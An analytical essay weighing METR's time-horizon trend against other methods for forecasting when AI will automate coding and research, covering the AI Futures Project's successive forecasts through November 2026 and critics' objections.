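The time horizon is the largest gap in Lifland's and Jurkovic's forecasts, at 42% and 49% of their totals, so the second method was not an independent check on the first. FutureSearch's forecasters gave the horizon only 17% of the total and thought that learning to work without tests and detailed instructions would take longer. Their median for a superhuman coder was 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. All three dates include the effect of AI speeding up the research along the way.

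The forecasters then adjusted for things outside both methods, such as geopolitics and the economy. Lifland's final median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, both later than the scenario's March 2027. Kokotajlo wrote in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog that his median for AGI was 2028. Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, the authors explain that 2027 was their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

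Their writing method also made the scenario fast. They wrote one period, then the period most likely to follow it, and so on until they reached an ending. Suppose a story has three steps, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A writer who always picks the more likely length finishes after 18 months, but all three steps are short only 22% of the time, and the median total is 30 months.

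The horizon trend also only covers progress up to the superhuman coder. For each later milestone, the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people would need to reach it without AI's help or more training compute, then divides by how much AI speeds them up. It gives a 15% chance that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) takes no further work, and otherwise a median of four years. It estimates that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve five times as fast, which shortens the four years to about ten months, or less if the speed-up grows on the way. Horizon measurements don't provide evidence about either the four years or the fivefold speed-up.

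### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model that simulates AI research from the present to superintelligence. The model still starts from METR's chart but does not extend horizons directly over time.

It first projects effective compute from its two parts, training compute and algorithms. Training compute depends on investment and chip supply. Algorithms improve through research, which takes human labour, AI labour and computing power for experiments.

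The model then makes the horizon a function of effective compute, much as Whitfill and colleagues do, so horizons grow more slowly if investment falters.

One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling gets. Suppose the next doubling requires effective compute to triple (an invented figure). If each doubling needs 10% less growth than the last, on a logarithmic scale, the second requires a 2.7-fold increase and the eleventh only about a 1.5-fold increase. Users can also set the parameter to zero, which gives an ordinary exponential, or make each doubling harder than the last.

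The forecaster also chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo chose three years and Lifland chose 125 years, which is 5.4 doublings longer. Those doublings would take about two and a half years at the 5.5 months per doubling that both assumed, and much less if each is easier than the last.

A reader of the project's blog argued that these thresholds might be too high because METR tests models with fairly simple software. With better tools for splitting up and checking work, the reader said, an agent could do the job with a shorter measured horizon. A project member agreed that lowering the threshold a little would be reasonable, but noted that METR had since compared its software with products such as Claude Code and become more confident in its results.

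There is feedback at every stage, because effective compute grows faster as agents automate more of the coding. Once coding is fully automated, the limit becomes research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AI whose taste matches the best human researcher's is a SAR.

After that, progress can accelerate without more computing power only if AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some simulations, AI goes from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, progress stops accelerating until companies add computing power.

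With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mostly because the model might contain mistakes and partly because it left out possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029. Both medians were later than those in the AI 2027 forecasts, mainly because the new model assumes that AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated. New data on AI's abilities mattered less.

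Many people saw the change as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news report based on The Guardian's coverage, quotes the risk expert Malcolm Murray as saying that many others had also moved their estimates later over the past year as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. Kokotajlo said that progress seemed somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that his group's estimates were now a bit longer.

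### The revisions of April and August 2026

Three months after the model came out, the medians moved the other way. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons:

- They switched to METR's enlarged task suite.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
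- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he requires from three years to one.

Three of these concern METR's measurements, which the post calls the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. The doubling time probably mattered most. A three-year horizon is 10.9 doublings from the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings that horizon 16 months closer, and lowering the threshold to one year brings it another six months closer. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, somewhat less than the combined 22 months, as one would expect if later doublings are shorter. Part of the shift may reflect changes to METR's tests rather than faster AI progress, since METR thinks the tasks it added explain some of the faster doubling.

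By August, Lifland and colleagues were less comfortable with horizons because of two large weaknesses. The threshold is uncertain, as discussed in the previous section, and people disagree strongly about how much easier each doubling is than the last, which can lead to vastly different dates. They kept horizons but added coding uplift and revenue as other ways to set the level of ability an Automated Coder requires.

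Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight because its threshold is clearer and its growth looks closer to exponential. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift was 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026. The gain over working without AI rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly to defer to colleagues who thought the growth was slower, and his simple extrapolation reaches an Automated Coder in May 2028.

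The revenue method links the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress. The forecasters expect growth to slow, so they assume it will be five- to sevenfold a year. They also guess a company's revenue when it first builds an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The AI Futures Project considers horizons easier to measure than uplift and a more direct test of coding than revenue.

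With Kokotajlo's settings, all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs to all three. The authors tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but they concede that they may have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own. The dates also depended more on the forecaster than on the method. The median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

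The August version also corrected a form of double counting. The earlier model treated current progress as what people would achieve without AI. If AI was already helping, effective compute had grown faster than in the model, so each doubling of the horizon had required more of it. The model then added AI's help to its projections and predicted its milestones too early.

### How the authors graded AI 2027

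*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. Grouping the quantitative predictions into categories gave averages of 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the main estimate to about 75% in July, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

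They use the pace as another way to forecast. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so this would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. At 75%, it would start in mid-2027. These dates assume that progress stays at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, but they expect slower growth in compute and staff to slow progress and AI's own research to speed it up.

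An earlier outside review, the autumn 2025 forum post *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more favorable to the scenario. It found that nearly everything predicted for August had happened by the end of September, putting reality about a month behind. Its author acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to check.

The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, and that uplift was, by the authors' own estimate, only 17% of what they had predicted. This is a serious objection because the scenario's acceleration depends on AI making researchers faster, and a company can build data centres on schedule without that happening. The project replied that the leading companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since passed it. Revenue is some evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure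 how much AI speeds up research. The authors also explained that part of the gap in uplift came from lowering their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario begins.

Some of the scenario's political predictions for mid-2026 failed too. The authors saw no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, and they judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the predicted level of security. Their prediction that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by around six months was about right, since one analysis puts the gap at seven months.

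Naam's complaint that the scenario's horizon curve was much too high, unlike these misses, depends on comparing benchmark tasks with real work.

### The November 2026 forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all now expected a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Lifland's previous median for a SAR was about 2030, and Kokotajlo's model had given a 50% chance of one before 2029.

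They named METR's report on Anthropic, published five days earlier, as the biggest single reason. From its central figures they calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

By Tadepalli's formula for software progress, research labour would have to become 2.6 times as productive to make that progress 1.7 times as fast. The productivity gain has to be larger than the speed-up because computing power stays fixed.

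The update uses six methods:

| Method | What it extends | Date for a SAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | Recent pace of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | How much more each point on the index speeds up research than the last | July or December 2027 |
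| Tom Davidson's toy model | A self-sustaining software acceleration, if one occurs | 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these extends the horizon trend. Horizons could still influence the filtered model indirectly, because it keeps the parameters of the August version, in which horizons were one of the three anchors.

Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 would reach that speed-up. The February 2027 date therefore comes from outcomes they had considered very unlikely, and they aren't sure why the model was wrong. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later.

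In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The evidence is mixed. Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert researchers' taste on tasks with checkable answers. Ten days after the forecast, METR published the test in which its staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. Choosing a worthwhile evaluation also takes taste, but nobody can check the answer automatically.

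The six dates also aren't independent evidence, because most of the methods start from METR's report or from figures that Anthropic published about itself. If Anthropic's past year was unusual, most of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

The horizon trend gives a later date. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 80% horizon in September 2026 was eight hours, and the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo required in April is eight doublings longer. At four months per doubling, AI would reach one year in May 2029, or in August 2028 if each doubling took 10% less time than the last. Both dates are for an Automated Coder, which the project places before a SAR. To reach one year by the end of 2027, horizons would have to double every 1.9 months, about twice as fast as METR has measured.

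That may be possible. Davidson estimates that full automation would shorten a four-month doubling time to between 1.3 and 2 months, and METR's chart doesn't include Anthropic's unreleased models. But if the November forecast is right, either horizons on METR's longer tasks should start growing much faster within months, or the one-year threshold is too high and AI can automate research with a shorter horizon.

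### Replies to the November forecast

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should get shorter but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He thought most of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration.

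Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected more strongly, although he had largely endorsed METR's findings a few weeks before. He argued that METR's study of how much AI speeds up AI research provides no evidence about the next step, from an AI that automates AI research to one that matches top experts in nearly every field. People who expect that step to take a long time usually argue that AI would need data from other kinds of work, which a faster AI laboratory doesn't automatically produce. They can therefore accept everything in METR's report without changing their view.

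His argument mainly affects the forecast of 35% to 65% for automating all white-collar work, which he summarises as predicting superintelligence in 2027. Part of that range is below 50%, so the forecasters don't all agree that it will happen so soon. His argument doesn't undermine the SAR forecast, because that milestone requires only AI research.

His other objection, that growth in experimental compute probably drove much of the acceleration, does apply to a SAR. If he is right, AI's contribution is smaller than the factor of 1.7 that the filtered model assumes, and simulations that match the smaller figure would reach a SAR later.

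## How much weight should timeline forecasts give to horizon extrapolation?

Horizon extrapolation deserves heavy weight in forecasts of software tasks with checkable answers, moderate weight in forecasts of when AI will automate coding, and little weight in dates for transformative AI. Critics have found faults in METR's tasks and human completion times, but most of these affect the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. A harder problem is that, in data from inside OpenAI, agents handling real research requests are improving quickly at succeeding half the time but slowly at succeeding reliably.

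### Why forecasters rely on the trend

METR's chart puts seven years of models on one scale, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary benchmarks don't last that long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the example of someone looking at speech-recognition scores in 2013, who might have predicted the scores for 2015 but couldn't have known that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

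Time horizons are also easier to understand than an index score. Most people can picture the difference between half a day's work and a full day's, but a gain of five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to them. Forecasters can also check a horizon forecast within months, which is how they learned that METR's main trend line from 2025 predicted growth that was too slow.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues still called METR's trend, despite its flaws, the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. They also considered the revenue of coding agents and, without giving them much weight, the views of researchers at AI companies, some of whom expected automated research even sooner than the forecasters did. But the best single piece of evidence doesn't necessarily deserve most of the weight, and by August the same forecasters preferred coding uplift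 as evidence.

Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The evidence against those forecasts has weakened, because horizons have since grown much faster than the study's main trend, but the study still seems to provide little evidence about AGI.

### Witkin's objections to the tasks and the people

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR admits. A program scores every task, and none involves other agents. Few tasks limit resources or penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks for messiness, and on the messiest half no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks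 METR should have led with that result.

The 30% figure is a good reason to expect shorter horizons on real work. It isn't evidence of slower growth, because it comes from models from 2025 and earlier, the best of which had horizons of an hour or two. To show that the trend itself is misleading, Witkin would need evidence that success on messy tasks is rising more slowly than success on clean ones.

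Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Of the 170 tasks in METR's first suite, 97 came from the HCAST collection, and about a third of HCAST's tasks have public solutions. Witkin matched 35 of METR's 46 task families. Eleven of those had public solutions, and the tasks themselves were public in another ten. Leaked answers could distort the growth rate as well as the horizons, since newer models train on more recent data and have had more chances to see them. However, METR built longer tasks in 2026, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon on them was close to the existing trend, which counts against leaked answers as the main explanation for the trend.

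Witkin considers the human completion times the worst problem. HCAST's 140 engineers came mainly from METR employees' professional networks, and METR used 286 successful attempts for the 97 tasks, or about three per task. He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so slower workers earned more.

METR paid bonuses for speed, so the incentive to work slowly was weaker than Witkin suggests, though it still existed. Suppose a worker earns $100 an hour on a task that takes people four hours on average. Every success earns a bonus of half the hourly rate times that average, or $200, and the fastest worker gets another $400. Someone who finishes first in three hours earns $900, and someone who succeeds in five hours without being fastest earns $700. But a worker with only a one-in-three chance of being fastest can expect about $133 from the speed bonus, little more than an extra hour's pay.

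Three people per task is a small sample. If individual workers' times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of three independent workers would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6, but such random errors largely cancel across a hundred tasks. Errors shared by all the workers don't cancel that way, though they can partly offset each other. METR's acquaintances were probably faster than typical programmers, which makes tasks look shorter, while hourly pay makes them look longer.

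Witkin's point about pay would affect the doubling time only if long tasks gave people more room to work slowly, which nobody has tested. If they did, METR would overestimate the length of long tasks the most, and recent horizons would appear to grow faster than they did.

### Marcus's objections to the bar and the subject

Marcus mainly objects to what people conclude from the chart. When some forecasters said that Claude Mythos Preview had "broken" the chart, he answered that METR's tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% success and even more at 95%. He is right, so many forecasters already prefer the 80% horizon. Using it delays a forecast by a little over two doubling times but hardly changes the growth rate.

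He also stresses that the chart covers only software. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do most things people can do in 16 hours, such as watching a new two-hour film and discussing its main plot points sensibly. He expected Mythos to score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of how many online jobs AI can do. This objection is very strong for forecasts of transformative AI, which have to cover the jobs METR leaves out, but it hardly matters for forecasts of when AI will automate coding.

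If every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure of capabilities, correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, a model that stays on the index's linear trend also stays on METR's exponential trend. Marcus took some comfort from Mythos being not far off the index's existing trend, but steady growth on the index is what we should expect if the horizon trend continues.

### Naam's comparison with real research

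Ramez Naam's objection in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) relies on data that Witkin and Marcus didn't have. The table compares the 80% horizons he found for agents working on OpenAI's and Google's own research with those he inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Company | 80% horizon on real research tasks | 80% horizon inferred from the index (calculated) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
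| OpenAI | about 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment | about 9 hours | 33 |
| Google | about 9 minutes | about 6 hours | 41 |

By the same comparison, the curve in the original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too high. Naam concedes that exponential growth would close a 100-fold gap in about seven doublings, so his argument depends mostly on his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew more slowly than METR's trend from June to October.

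Naam made little use of data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published anything as detailed. His comparison therefore largely leaves out the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR's report on Anthropic implies that the evidence the company redacted makes a stronger case than the evidence it published. Naam, by contrast, says people shouldn't have to rely on evidence they can't see.

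### How OpenAI and Google measure success

OpenAI explained its method in September 2026. An AI classifier examines researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimates how long a person would need for each task and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome and omits from its chart any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The September figures included successes that needed help. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a researcher had stepped in at least once. OpenAI's November update instead reported the tasks that agents completed on their own, which is closer to METR's setup, where agents get no help.

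AI agents' success rates vary widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for creating environments to train and test models.

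Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but according to Naam it covers only one period, so it doesn't show a growth rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is taking over some parts of the work. METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic may therefore not apply to every leading company.

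OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, because the claim is about well-defined work under human direction and OpenAI gave no success rate.

### Are the two kinds of horizon comparable?

OpenAI's reported success rates allow a rough version of METR's calculation. The table gives the results of fitting METR's curve to the two published ranges of task length, with each range represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

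| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | about 18 months |

The 80% horizon for October happens to match Naam's adjusted figure, although he had more data and made corrections that this calculation doesn't. It also barely grew, as he found. But the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, only a little slower than METR's four months. The 50% result is more trustworthy because there are only two points per month and both 80% figures are far below the lengths used in the fit.

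The gap between benchmark and workplace is also smaller at a 50% success rate. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks is about 18 times the 2.2 hours calculated here. Unfamiliarity with the code, which slowed METR's outside contractors 5- to 18-fold, could explain most of that gap if OpenAI's classifier estimates how long tasks would take an experienced insider.

The classifier's time estimates may be inaccurate too. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how many hours of work proposed code changes took. The models agreed closely on which changes took longest, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. An error of that size equals 1.3 doublings. It wouldn't affect OpenAI's growth rate if the classifier made the same error every month.

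METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand over, so a changing mix of tasks could affect the growth rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from which tasks researchers choose. Suppose all requests are either monitoring tasks, where agents succeed 79% of the time, or tasks that involve writing code to run finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rises from 40% to 60% of requests, overall success rises from 47% to 57% although the agents haven't improved. The bias can also go the other way if researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents.

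No agent could complete a request that is ambiguous or impossible, or one where a tool fails, and the 80% horizon is especially sensitive to such requests. If they made up 10% of OpenAI's requests, removing them would raise the 80% horizon in October from 16 to 26 minutes and the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 3 hours. If they made up 20%, no agent could reach 80% success at any task length. METR's tasks have far fewer such faults. Naam tried to correct for such requests, but the correction depends on a guess about how common they are.

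A forecaster should therefore not read METR's 80% horizon as the length of task a company can safely hand over to an agent. The comparison doesn't show that METR's growth rate is wrong for real work, since the 50% horizon has grown almost as fast inside OpenAI as in METR's data. Short horizons at 80% also understate how useful agents are to people who can check their work. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024.

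### What the other methods offer

Making tests more realistic won't necessarily solve the problem. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that predicting job automation from benchmarks is fundamentally flawed, using the example of GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI built with hundreds of experts. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes more unusual experiments, including a real café and shop where AI managers handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

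Forecasters can also use evidence that doesn't come from tasks of a given length. Each method has a different weak point:

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon extrapolation | Seven years of data on one scale | Nobody knows which horizon is enough |
| Coding uplift | The target is easier to define | Today's value comes largely from staff surveys |
| Revenue | Companies can count it | Prices and spare computing power also affect it |
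| Epoch Capabilities Index | Needs no long tasks or human times | A score doesn't correspond to any particular job |
| Expert panels | Can weigh evidence that no chart contains | Members may share the same sources and biases |
| Economic growth models | Can include the whole economy | The most important parameters are guesses |

The index is the measure most closely related to the horizon trend. According to the Russian report, OpenAI's internally tracked progress has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI has measured 14 points a year since late 2024. At five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, these rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. Adding the index to METR's chart therefore gives a forecaster a steadier estimate of the growth rate, but no new information about how benchmark results carry over to work.

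Expert judgement is the method least like trend extrapolation, but its value depends on which experts forecasters ask. Kokotajlo and colleagues argued that if no researchers at AI companies thought AI could automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do is weak evidence in favour. But these researchers may have a stake in the answer, and many formed their opinions partly by looking at METR's chart.

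Growth models describe how an economy's output responds to labour, capital and new ideas. Of these methods, they come closest to the definition of transformative AI because they directly estimate AI's effect on the economy. Their estimates depend on how easily AI can replace people in each kind of work, which forecasters disagree about.

Some people prefer market prices to any of these. The writer Richard Hanania observes that those who see AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or disaster listen to people in the industry. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have reason to be careful. But a share price reflects one company's expected profits and could rise or fall for many reasons unrelated to when AI will automate research.

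### A worked example of weighting

Suppose a forecaster combines three methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers, using the invented probabilities below. The median for the horizon method is mid-2029, about when the 80% horizon would reach a work-year if it doubled every four months. The median is mid-2028 for the uplift method and the end of 2036 for the expert panel.

| By the end of | Horizon extrapolation | Coding uplift | Expert panel |
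| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 35% | 4% |
| 2028 | 35% | 65% | 9% |
| 2029 | 65% | 80% | 15% |
| 2030 | 80% | 88% | 22% |
| 2032 | 91% | 94% | 35% |

The forecaster averages the probabilities that the methods give for each date. With equal weight on uplift and the panel and none on horizons, the median is April 2030, when uplift gives about 83% and the panel about 17%. Averaging the two medians would give late 2032. The next table raises the weight on horizons and splits the rest equally between the other two methods.

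| Weight on horizons | Median | Chance by the end of 2027 | Chance of arrival after 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | April 2030 | 20% | 36% |
| 25% | November 2029 | 17% | 29% |
| 50% | September 2029 | 15% | 22% |
| 75% | July 2029 | 12% | 16% |
| 100% | June 2029 | 10% | 9% |

Giving horizon extrapolation full weight instead of none moves the median by only ten months, because its date lies between the other two. But it lowers the chance of a late arrival from more than a third to less than a tenth, so a forecaster who relies on horizons alone would be too confident if the panel's doubts have any merit.

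The horizon threshold matters about as much as the weight. If the forecaster requires a horizon of eight work-years instead of one, the dates in the horizon column move a year later. With half the weight on horizons, the median moves from September 2029 to June 2030. Working out what length of task an AI would have to complete is more useful than arguing about whether horizons deserve 50% or 75% of the weight.

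The weights also overlap. If the panel based half of its opinion on METR's chart, a forecaster who gives 50% to horizon extrapolation and 25% to the panel would in effect give the chart about 62%.

Real forecasts also differ most in the late years. In August, the three forecasters whose medians Lifland and colleagues published put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder arriving by January or June 2027, depending on the forecaster. Their dates for a 90% chance were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland.

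### Acting on a flawed model

Some critics think forecasts built on such uncertain trends do more harm than good. After examining the AI 2027 model, titotal concluded that people shouldn't popularise forecasts of this kind, because readers base serious life decisions on them, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. In judging the model, titotal applied the standard of physics, where researchers take a model seriously if it has a strong conceptual justification or has passed tests against data.

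However, people who ignore the forecasts are implicitly forecasting that AI won't change much in the years they are planning for. A rough model with stated assumptions is easier to correct than a vague expectation. The AI Futures Project, for example, corrected its 2025 model after titotal found mistakes in it.

How much a flawed model should influence a decision depends on what happens if the model is wrong. Someone who saves less for a few years because of a short timeline can usually recover, but someone who spends everything can't, so titotal's warning applies much more strongly to the second person. Governments face a harder choice, because a law they could pass within two years may be quite different from one they would prepare over twenty, and no single plan suits both. They could also lose credibility they need later if they act early on a forecast that fails.

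Naam thinks forecasters should now rely on the available data about real work, though he doesn't blame them for building models when companies published none. OpenAI's figures are the best of these data, but they cover less than a year at one company, which changed its method between September and November. For now, a forecaster can reasonably take the growth rate from METR's longer series and use the company data to judge how far agents' reliability at work lags behind their benchmark horizons.
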